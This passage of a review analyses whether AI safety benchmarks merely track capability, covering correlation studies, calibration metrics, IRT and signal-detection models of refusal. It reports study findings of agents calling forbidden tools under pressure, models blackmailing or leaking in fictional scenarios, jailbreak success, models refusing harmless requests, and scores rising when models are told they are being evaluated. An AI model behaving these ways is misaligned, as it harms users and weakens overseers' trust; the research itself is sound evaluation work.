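5. Reverse any safety benchmark on which a high score is bad, and compute each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score.

The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models and 78.3% in the base models. Among the chat models, each of the twelve benchmarks has a correlation of between 0.62 and 0.90 with the capability score. The benchmarks' weights are therefore probably fairly even, and a plain average would rank the models in much the same order.

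A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models. If d is the gap between a model's rank on one measure and its rank on the other, and there are n models without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

With 26 models, a rank correlation of 0.82 means a model's capability and safety ranks typically differ by about 4.5 places. The typical gap is 8.7 places at a correlation of 0.33, and 10.6 for two unrelated rankings. Because rank correlation uses only the order of the models, a safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability even if its best and worst models have very similar scores.

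As reference points for a high correlation, Ren and colleagues cite the average correlation of 0.68 between capability benchmarks and the correlation of 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. They call anything below 0.40 low. As a check, they also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they estimated for most models as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and usually got similar results.

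### The results in 2024

These are the correlations for the chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher is safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | drawing correct inferences from text chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
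| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | good replies over several turns, as marked by a language model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | winning people's votes against another model | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | not complying | −0.18 |
| HarmBench, three kinds of jailbreak | not complying | −0.28 to −0.43 |
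| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.89 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. In the abstract of the conference version, they make the stronger claim that capability largely explains the variance on many safety benchmarks. A correlation must be above 0.71 to explain more than half of the variance in ranks. The correlations in the top five rows of the table are above that threshold, but Chatbot Arena, at 0.62, shares only 38% of its variance with capability. The correlations in the middle of the table are also imprecise. Even if the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval around Discrim-Eval's 0.33 would run from roughly −0.1 to 0.6.

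Benchmarks in the same field can correlate very differently with general capability. ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test all come under machine ethics, yet their correlations range from 0.82 to −0.67. This may be because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise the right answer, while the other two test what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlations.

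Adversarial robustness benchmarks differ just as sharply in how closely they follow capability. ANLI and AdvGLUE are static tests, or fixed sets of tricky questions with correct answers, and they correlate with capability at 0.82 and 0.66. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to ordinary language tasks. Those tasks already correlated with capability at 0.62, so the added difficulty did not separate robustness from capability. Results for jailbreaks, which Ren and colleagues class as dynamic attacks, had a weak negative correlation with capability. They found the same contrast in image classifiers. Accuracy on naturally confusing photographs correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.98, while resistance to pixel changes computed to cause errors correlated with it at −0.42.

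The contrast between static and dynamic attacks may not be the real explanation, though. The jailbreaks were transfer attacks, prepared in advance and reused on every model, so they did not adapt to the model under test. They also differ from ANLI in what counts as success, since a model passes ANLI by answering correctly and HarmBench by not complying. The image results don't test the explanation cleanly either, because the two correlations come from different panels. Many of the classifiers in the second panel were copies of one network trained to withstand stronger and stronger attacks, and such training tends to reduce ordinary accuracy.

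Safety scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, fell as capability rose in all three subjects (correlations of −0.88, −0.81 and −0.86). Ren and colleagues rightly say that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing, since a developer cannot improve the score by making the model more capable. But the negative correlations are so strong that WMDP is very nearly a capability test scored in reverse, so it is not evidence of a separate safety trait.

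### The metric can decide the answer

Two ways of scoring the same replies can lead to opposite conclusions about capability, most clearly when measuring calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

The Brier score measures the average squared distance between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that a model gives some answers with confidence c and that a share a of them are right. The average squared distance for those answers is

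a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The term (a − c)² is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The term a(1 − a), called refinement, does not depend on confidence and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error averages only the calibration term over all answers and takes the square root.

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always states 70% confidence is poorly calibrated, yet it has a better (lower) Brier score of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

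Ren and colleagues reversed both metrics so that higher was better, then compared them with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Across the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score and 0.201 for RMS calibration error. Ranking models by Brier score would therefore mostly mean ranking them by accuracy. The Brier score is still reasonable for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because accuracy then usually stays about the same. The low correlation for RMS calibration error is less robust than the high one for the Brier score, because the RMS correlation rises to 0.48 on PIQA, a common-sense benchmark, which puts it above the 0.40 threshold.

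TruthfulQA shows a similar effect. Its multiple-choice version correlates with capability at 0.81. When models write their own answers and a judge marks only whether they are true, the correlation drops to 0.33. It rises to 0.73 when the score also rewards informative answers. A weak model can stay truthful by declining to comment, but the combined score doesn't reward this because such answers are uninformative.

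*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) is a parallel study of tests for AI agents, which are models that act through tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The paper computes R-Judge scores in four ways and compares them with scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, across 20 models.

| R-Judge metric | What it measures | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
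|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | share of safe records labelled safe | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Recall | share of unsafe records labelled unsafe | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of specificity and recall | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| F1, the official metric | harmonic mean of recall and precision | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy follows MMLU more closely than recall or specificity does, probably because a model inclined to say "unsafe" gains recall and loses specificity. Averaging the two largely cancels this inclination, so the score mostly reflects the ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones, which more knowledgeable models tend to have.

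The official metric has a further problem, because a model can do well on it without reading the records. Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a model always answers "unsafe", it catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, written π. Therefore

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

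In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π = 0.527 and labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the highest specificity at 0.97, got an F1 of 0.702, barely better than the constant answer.

Specificity is also unreliable as a headline metric, because a model that always answers "safe" scores a perfect 1. Balanced accuracy gives a model only 0.5 if it always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe", and it correlates strongly with capability. The near-zero correlation between specificity and capability is therefore weak evidence that R-Judge measures something separate from capability.

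### What later panels repeat

The 2024 figures are out of date. The most capable models in that panel were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, and Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis. But several of the patterns have since reappeared.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) estimates a general reasoning ability for each of 100 open-weight models released by March 2025 and correlates it with their benchmark scores. The correlation for WMDP is −0.89, the same as in 2024. For BBQ, the social bias benchmark, it is 0.85, close to the 0.77 that Ren and colleagues found for the half of its questions with an answer in the passage. Jailbreak benchmarks are again only weakly related to capability, but most of the correlations have changed sign. HarmBench was at −0.18 or lower in the earlier chat models and is now at 0.32, and three sets of jailbreak prompts fall between 0.14 and 0.27. The comparison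 is rough because the two studies used different statistics and prompts. Developers may have put more safety training into their stronger models by 2025, which would explain the change.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* finds that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour have a strong negative correlation with capability, which fits the earlier results for sycophancy and WMDP. The paper's findings held in separate analyses of models released before and after October 2024. Over-refusal is a clear exception. In absolute value, OR-Bench's correlations with other over-refusal benchmarks are on average 0.52 to 0.62 larger than its correlations with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks.

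Scores on tests of what models do, rather than what they know, also still correlate only weakly with general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models acting as agents take risky actions in areas such as cybersecurity. Its safety score has a correlation of only about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues had listed the leaderboard as a safety benchmark, under alignment, whereas *PropensityBench* uses it to measure general capability. This difference lends some support to the earlier complaint about the leaderboard.

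### Objections to the method

A high correlation does not show that two benchmarks measure the same thing. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Similarly, a developer with a large budget may buy both more compute and more safety training, so capability and safety would rise together without being one trait. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They say only that safety benchmarks may be cases of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of treating two things as different because they have different names. That claim is convincing for QUALITY, a reading test. For MT-Bench, it depends on whether the judge's scores reflect anything besides competence, which a correlation cannot show.

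*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tried to remove such group differences. It gave ten frontier models the same 500 knowledge questions in each of ten languages and measured how often attacks succeeded in each language. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). It then subtracted each model's average and each language's average to test whether a model is safer in the languages it knows unusually well, and the correlation fell to −0.03. This suggests that differences between whole models and whole languages produced the original correlation. The evidence is weaker than it looks because accuracy differed little between languages (89.2% in English and 86.2% in German, for example), so what remains after the subtraction may be largely noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

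Models of similar capability can also behave very differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that three models with similar results on MMLU and GPQA avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios 99%, 70% and 19% of the time. The paper also compared scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with scores on a separate set of jailbreak prompts. With capability held constant, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but capability is unlikely to explain the correlation.

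Another objection is that the correlations depend on which models are in the panel and how developers trained them, so they are not fixed properties of the benchmarks. *Safetywashing* itself contains good evidence for this. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlates with capability at −0.79 in its base models but only −0.31 in its chat models. Ren and colleagues write that using base models does not markedly change the analysis, which is true for sycophancy (−0.66 in base models and −0.67 in chat models) but not for these jailbreaks. The prompts and most of the model families are the same, so the difference probably comes from the chat models' extra training. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP could likewise shrink or change sign. Someone could even deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by adding small, heavily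 safety-trained models to the panel. Ren and colleagues sensibly recommend recalculating the correlations regularly as training methods change, but this means that one panel's correlation is not enough to certify a benchmark permanently.

Another fair objection is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A hospital choosing a model wants truthful answers, whether they come from special training or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models grow. They ask publishers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation with capability and to look for properties that do not simply improve with scale.

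That advice is reasonable for directing research, but a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have an expected correlation of zero with capability. To show that a benchmark measures a separate safety trait, its publishers would also need to show that it agrees with other tests of that trait after controlling for capability, as AgentHarm and the jailbreak prompts do.

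## Do safety and reasoning separate when both are analysed together?

Safety and reasoning separate when one analysis includes enough tests of both. The correlations with capability in the previous section mostly relied on a capability score calculated from capability benchmarks alone. A joint analysis instead estimates the dimensions from the pattern of passes and failures across safety and reasoning items together, so a safety dimension appears only if it is needed to explain that pattern.

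### Analyses with few safety tests

Early factor analyses of language models found no safety dimension, probably because they included so few tests that could have revealed one. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found that three correlated factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explain 82% of the variance. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which they expected with so few models.

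BBQ loaded on the reasoning factor at 1.01 and TruthfulQA at 1.03. (With an oblique rotation, a loading is a regression weight and can exceed 1.) A test of recognising toxic comments loaded on the same factor at 0.83. But only eight of the 29 models had been trained to follow instructions, and none of the 27 tasks tested whether models refuse harmful requests, so no method could have found a refusal dimension in that data.

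Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed a larger table of 60 instruction-tuned models and 44 tasks, and kept eight factors. BBQ again grouped with tests of comprehension and knowledge. The team named one factor "social and ethical judgment", but its two highest loadings were only 0.38 and 0.33, the second for MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Eight factors may be too many, since the team kept those with eigenvalues above 1, which chance alone can produce. However, all eight reappeared with little change when the team removed a random 30% of the models.

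A reasoning factor may also partly reflect model size. In the 29-model panel, all three factors correlate at 0.49 to 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factor analyses of language models often extract a stand-in for size because they leave size out.

### How BenchMIRT works

BenchMIRT, which the non-profit institute Ai2 released in September 2026, applies multidimensional IRT to safety and reasoning together. It uses the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models.

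With two dimensions, the multidimensional formula given earlier becomes P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d), where θ₁ is reasoning ability, θ₂ is safety, and a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations for each. Ai2 fitted the model without specifying which benchmarks were supposed to measure which ability. Stewart and colleagues compare this kind of exploratory analysis to unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for structure in unlabelled data.

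Suppose a question about social bias has discriminations of 1.5 for reasoning and 0.5 for safety, and an intercept of d = 0. A model one standard deviation above average in reasoning and average in safety passes with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82. If the model is average in reasoning and one standard deviation above average in safety, the probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62. Failing this question is therefore better evidence of weak reasoning than of bias.

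The method allows an item to depend on both abilities, so it can also detect different kinds of item within one benchmark. The two-step method of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rules this out by assumption.

Ai2 found two dominant dimensions, safety and general reasoning, and got the same two each time it repeated the analysis from scratch. These repeats are good evidence that the fitting procedure is stable, but they don't test whether other models or benchmarks would produce the same dimensions. BenchMIRT also predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a baseline that predicted each answer from the model's overall score on the benchmark. Some of that gain must come from accounting for question difficulty, so a one-dimensional IRT model would be a better baseline for judging what the second dimension adds.

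### The correlations and their signs

In Ai2's published table, HarmBench has a correlation of −0.90 with safety. The minus sign is arbitrary and doesn't mean that safer models are worse at refusing harmful requests. If an analyst reverses the sign of θ₂ for every model and of a₂ for every item, each product a₂θ₂ stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. The data therefore cannot determine which end of the axis is the safe one. Only the size of each correlation and whether two benchmarks have the same sign are meaningful.

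The table below reverses the whole safety column, so that a positive number means that safer models score higher.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | correct answers on a broad exam | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| GPQA | correct answers to graduate science questions | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 0.72 | 0.34 |
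| MATH | solving mathematics problems | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | not complying with harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | mostly, resisting jailbreaks | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT | not complying with harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | answering safe prompts and refusing unsafe ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | avoiding toxic content | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | answering without relying on stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
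| WMDP | lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Most benchmarks fit their labels. All six reasoning benchmarks correlate more strongly with reasoning (0.67 to 0.97) than with safety (0 to 0.41). Six of the ten safety benchmarks mainly test resistance to harmful requests, and these correlate with safety at 0.84 to 0.91. Models that are better at mathematics look less safe with the column's published signs, but tend to be somewhat safer when those signs are reversed.

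XSTest correlates about equally with safety and reasoning, as one might expect from a benchmark that mixes harmless and harmful prompts. WildJailbreak also mixes them, but its 250 harmless prompts, which correlate more with reasoning, make up only a ninth of the benchmark and hardly affect the total. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items correlate more with reasoning, while its standard and contextual items correlate more with safety. This supports the separation that Stewart and colleagues found with a different panel. ToxiGen correlates weakly with both abilities, perhaps because the average score is already 92%.

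BBQ and WMDP both correlate much more strongly with reasoning than with safety, but in opposite directions. A model does well on WMDP if it either refuses to give dangerous knowledge or fails to give it. If the models that refuse harmful requests also refused WMDP's questions, WMDP would correlate positively with the safety dimension. The correlation is −0.21 and not statistically significant, so refusals probably contribute little to the score.

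A bad WMDP score therefore indicates that a model could help with an attack, not that it is willing to. Two models that refuse every harmful request can have very different WMDP scores if one knows more biology. Knowledge still matters for safety, especially in open-weight models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing. But WMDP and HarmBench measure different things, and averaging their scores would penalise a model for being knowledgeable.

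### What BenchMIRT leaves open

Ai2 cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Its own set has six benchmarks of reasoning and six of resistance to harmful requests, which makes those two dimensions easy to find. It has no truthfulness test like TruthfulQA, so the analysis could not have found the truthfulness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found to be almost unrelated to refusal. "Safety" in BenchMIRT mostly means resistance to harmful requests, so the result is not evidence that all of safety is one dimension.

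The panel has no closed models and nothing released after March 2025, so the results may not carry over to current models. The data also cover far more questions than models, which is unusual for IRT. A standard two-dimensional model has three parameters per question, or more than 100,000 here, which must be estimated from at most 100 answers to each question. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing, for which statisticians developed the usual estimation methods. The estimates for individual questions are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern across benchmarks. For ranking models on random held-out questions, Ai2 found that the ordinary benchmark average does slightly better than BenchMIRT.

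### Two agent benchmarks that seem to disagree

For agents, safety is almost unrelated to general quality on one benchmark and positively related to it on another. *PropensityBench* gives an agent a task and two tools that are supposed to achieve the same result. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure, such as a tighter deadline or a threat to replace it. It fails the scenario if it ever calls the forbidden tool.

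The 12 models' failure rates ranged from 10.5% of the scenarios for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few models, the correlation of about 0.10 between safety and LMArena rating is very imprecise. Even if the models were independent of one another, its 95% interval would run from roughly −0.5 to 0.6.

Still, the design gives a good reason to expect a weak relation. The instructions identify the dangerous tool, so an agent does not need to work out which one it is. When asked directly whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models said no in more than 99% of cases on average. The differences in their scores must therefore come mainly from how they acted on this knowledge.

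*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 570 cases that require long sequences of actions. Agents that were better at following instructions generally had higher safe rates. The danger is often hidden. For example, a user asks the agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" and pay with the card used last time, without saying who they are or which of several saved cards to use. A safe agent notices the ambiguity and asks. In other cases, a malicious user splits a harmful goal into steps that look harmless, and the agent passes only if it detects the plan and stops.

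Recognising these dangers takes comprehension, so the outcome partly depends on capability. One of the nine risk types, inefficient planning, is fairly close to a capability test. Chen and colleagues also exclude runs that break down for technical reasons, unless the agent had already done something unsafe. If they had counted all these runs as safe instead, incompetent agents would have looked safer and the positive relation would probably have been weaker.

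In terms of the IRT formula, items in PropensityBench should have a reasoning discrimination near zero, while those in LPS-Bench should have a clearly positive one. Five models appear in both panels, which allows a rough check:

| Model | Scenarios without the forbidden tool | Safe rate on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 3.3% |
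| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.0% | 17.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B avoided the forbidden tool more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model. But on the long tasks, Gemini's safe rate was more than three times Llama's. The explanation predicts this pattern, but five models are too few to confirm it.

The two studies also measured general quality differently. One used LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes, while Chen and colleagues used instruction-following, which seems closer to obeying a safety rule. In BenchMIRT, too, IFEval correlates more strongly with safety than MMLU-Pro does. Some of the positive relation in LPS-Bench may reflect a difference between proprietary and open-weight developers. All seven proprietary models had higher average safe rates than all six open-weight models (the lowest proprietary average was 17.1% and the highest open-weight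 average was 14.8%). Chen and colleagues suggest that safety tuning may be part of the reason.

### Are safer models less useful?

Usefulness differs from capability, because a very capable model can still be useless to someone whose harmless request it declines. In 2024 Sun and colleagues reported that trustworthiness and utility are positively related, and that trustworthiness rankings often resemble those on leaderboards such as MT-Bench. But they defined utility as effectiveness at language tasks such as reasoning and summarising, so their finding is about capability.

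Their examples also come from tests that require comprehension, so a positive relation is unsurprising. Models good at classifying stereotypes rejected stereotyped statements more reliably, and models good at drawing inferences from text were more resistant to adversarial changes in wording. The same study found that Llama 2 7B refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts, which could make it frustrating to use even though its model family did well on many of the trustworthiness tests.

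*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a successor by some of the same team, still lists exaggerated caution as a problem that reduces utility. By then the gap between proprietary and open models had narrowed, and some open models matched or surpassed the leading proprietary ones in trustworthiness.

Tests of agents can measure usefulness more directly, by checking whether the agent finishes the task. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) did this for 12 models in 2,688 runs, and the judge of task completion did not see the safety verdicts. Models that resisted more attacks tended to complete more tasks (the rank correlation between attack success and completion was −0.853). This is strong evidence against a simple trade-off between safety and usefulness in that setting. However, a more capable agent may be better at both finishing tasks and spotting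 attacks, so the result doesn't show that safety itself makes agents useful. *Safety, or Just Capability?* adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores and found no remaining association between any of three agent-safety scores and success on τ²-bench, a separate test of task completion.

Individual runs can also look quite different from averages over models. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The agents completed the task in 97.4% of unsafe runs, while the published totals imply that they did so in only about 86% of the other runs. A user who checks only the finished work may therefore not notice that an agent crossed a safety boundary. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) similarly found that large differences in task success between models that control robots did not come with comparable differences in safety.

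Many benchmarks cannot be used to answer this question. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 60% of the benchmarks in its core set measure only unsafe behaviour. An agent that refused every task would look perfectly safe on such a benchmark.

### What "separable" means

Safety and reasoning can be separate dimensions even if they correlate. Ai2 does not give the correlation between its two ability scores, but its table limits the possible values. MMLU-Pro follows reasoning almost perfectly, at 0.97, and correlates with safety at 0.21, so reasoning itself cannot have a very different correlation with safety. Because the three correlations must be compatible with one another, the correlation between reasoning and safety must be at least

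0.97 × 0.21 − √(1 − 0.97²) × √(1 − 0.21²) = −0.03.

The same argument for StrongREJECT gives an upper limit:

−0.16 × 0.84 + √(1 − 0.16²) × √(1 − 0.84²) = 0.40.

Allowing for rounding, the correlation between the two abilities lies between about −0.05 and 0.4. A moderate positive correlation is therefore entirely possible.

The spread in safety among models with the same reasoning ability is a better test of separability than zero correlation, because an orthogonal rotation makes the axes uncorrelated without changing the fit. If the correlation between reasoning and safety were 0.4, reasoning would account for 16% of the variance in safety, and the standard deviation of safety among models of equal reasoning ability would still be √(1 − 0.16), or 92%, of its value across the whole panel.

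## How much of a safety score is readiness to refuse?

Readiness to refuse explains much of the agreement among benchmarks of harmful requests, but very little of the scores for truthfulness or bias. A model trained to refuse more requests of every kind will score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, even if it is no better at recognising harm, but lower on OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

Cui and colleagues found this pattern in 32 models from 2023 and 2024. Models that refused more of OR-Bench's toxic prompts also refused more of the harmless prompts in its hard subset, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same exchange within one product. The March 2023 version refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts. The January 2024 version refused only 13% of them, but it also refused just 62% of the toxic prompts. (These rates overstate everyday over-refusal, because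 the hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models had already refused.)

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models should act, explains that the theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. In refusal, the signal is harm and the report is a refusal. The theory assumes that each request gives the model evidence of harm, that harmful requests give more on average than harmless ones, and that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

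Let H be the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts and F its refusal rate on harmless ones. The function z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.64. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, in standard deviations. It is zero for a model that refuses both equally often. The criterion c is the position of the refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c indicates a bias toward refusing, and a positive c indicates a bias toward complying.

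Here are two invented models:

| | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Model B | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

Model A scores higher on harmful requests, but B is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If B's refusal threshold were adjusted so that it refused 95% of the harmful prompts, as A does, it would refuse 20% of the harmless ones, half as many as A. A would still rank first on a suite with four benchmarks of harmful requests and one of over-refusal, with an average score of 88% to B's 83%.

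Real models show the same reversal. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents decline tasks they should not carry out. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and c rose from 0.13 to 0.47. These values imply that GPT-5.5 declined about 66% of the tasks it should have declined, down from 71%, while its refusals of legitimate tasks fell from 21% to 9%. A benchmark containing only tasks that should be declined would show a decline in safety, although the newer model discriminates better. By contrast, DeepSeek's new generation mainly became readier to act, since c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32).

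Such comparisons depend on the assumption of equal spread. If harmful requests varied 1.73 times as much as harmless ones in how harmful they appear, A and B could be the same model with different thresholds. One pair of rates per model cannot rule this out, but measuring each model at several thresholds could.

### Why harmful prompts alone are not enough

Solving the two formulas for the refusal rates gives

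z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

A benchmark of harmful requests measures only H, and a model can have a high H because of good discrimination, a low threshold or both. Two such benchmarks would therefore correlate strongly whichever of these varied across the panel. Harmless prompts supply the missing information, because over a panel of models

covariance of z(H) and z(F) = variance of c − (variance of d′)/4.

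Models that refuse more harmful prompts will also refuse more harmless ones if the models differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing, but fewer if they differ mainly in how well they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit the first case. In their panel, refusing HarmBench or SORRY-Bench prompts correlates at 0.67 to 0.77 with refusing the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench. If d′ and c are unrelated across models and r is that correlation, the criterion accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance in refusal, or about 85%. The estimate is rough because the team correlated IRT abilities, not z values. Measurement noise would make the true share higher than this, and a relation between d′ and c would make it lower.

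The choice of harmless prompts also affects d′. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a finding that one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks. If H stayed the same, that difference would change d′ by 1.33, more than twice the gap between models A and B. Values of d′ are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same prompts.

### What system prompts change

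A system prompt is a standing instruction that an operator places before the user's messages. It can change a model's behaviour without changing the model, so it is a good way to test whether the criterion can move separately from sensitivity. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote 72 system prompts in eight families. One family stresses helpful answers, another refusing unsafe requests, and a third asking for clarification. Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. Vague prompts only name a priority, explicit ones state when it applies, and the clearest ones add a default for doubtful cases.

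Ten open-weight models responded to 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest. Three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest because of the cost. The effect sizes below are partial η², the share of variance a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| What differs | Effect on sensitivity d′ | Effect on criterion c |
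|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| The family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| The clarity of the system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The average criterion was 0.553 under prompts that stress answering and 0.302 under prompts that stress refusing, and it was lower under the latter in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this shift raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% on harmful prompts and from 4% to 7% on harmless ones. An operator could therefore gain about seven points on a harm benchmark by adding one instruction, even if the model got no better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

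Clearer prompts also made models more ready to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with the clearest ones, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

System prompts did affect sensitivity somewhat. Average d′ was 2.46 under prompts that stress answering and 2.25 under prompts that tell the model to rely on evidence. Because d′ is halved in the formula for each refusal rate, this gap of 0.21 changes z(H) by about 0.1, whereas the criterion gap of 0.25 changes it by the full 0.25. The prompts thus affected both, but the criterion more, and this difference held up when Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

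The sensitivity measure, d′, counts only outright refusals, so a model that declines a harmful request and offers a safe alternative gets no credit. A human rater agreed with the automated labels on 72 of 105 replies, and most of the disagreements involved this kind of safe help. The d′ values therefore measure how well models separate harmful requests from harmless ones by refusing, and may underestimate how well they recognise harm.

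An earlier experiment by Cui and colleagues had a similar result. When they instructed models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts, from 62%, and by about 55 points on harmless ones, from 13%. These increases leave d′ at about 1.4 but move c from 0.4 to −1.2. Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and only 10 on harmless ones, so the trade-off from a cautious prompt varies between models.

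When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, the models' estimated ability on HarmBench's standard items rose by a median of 1.69. On a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1, that would move an average model to roughly the 95th percentile. The experiment did not include harmless prompts, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from a greater readiness to refuse.

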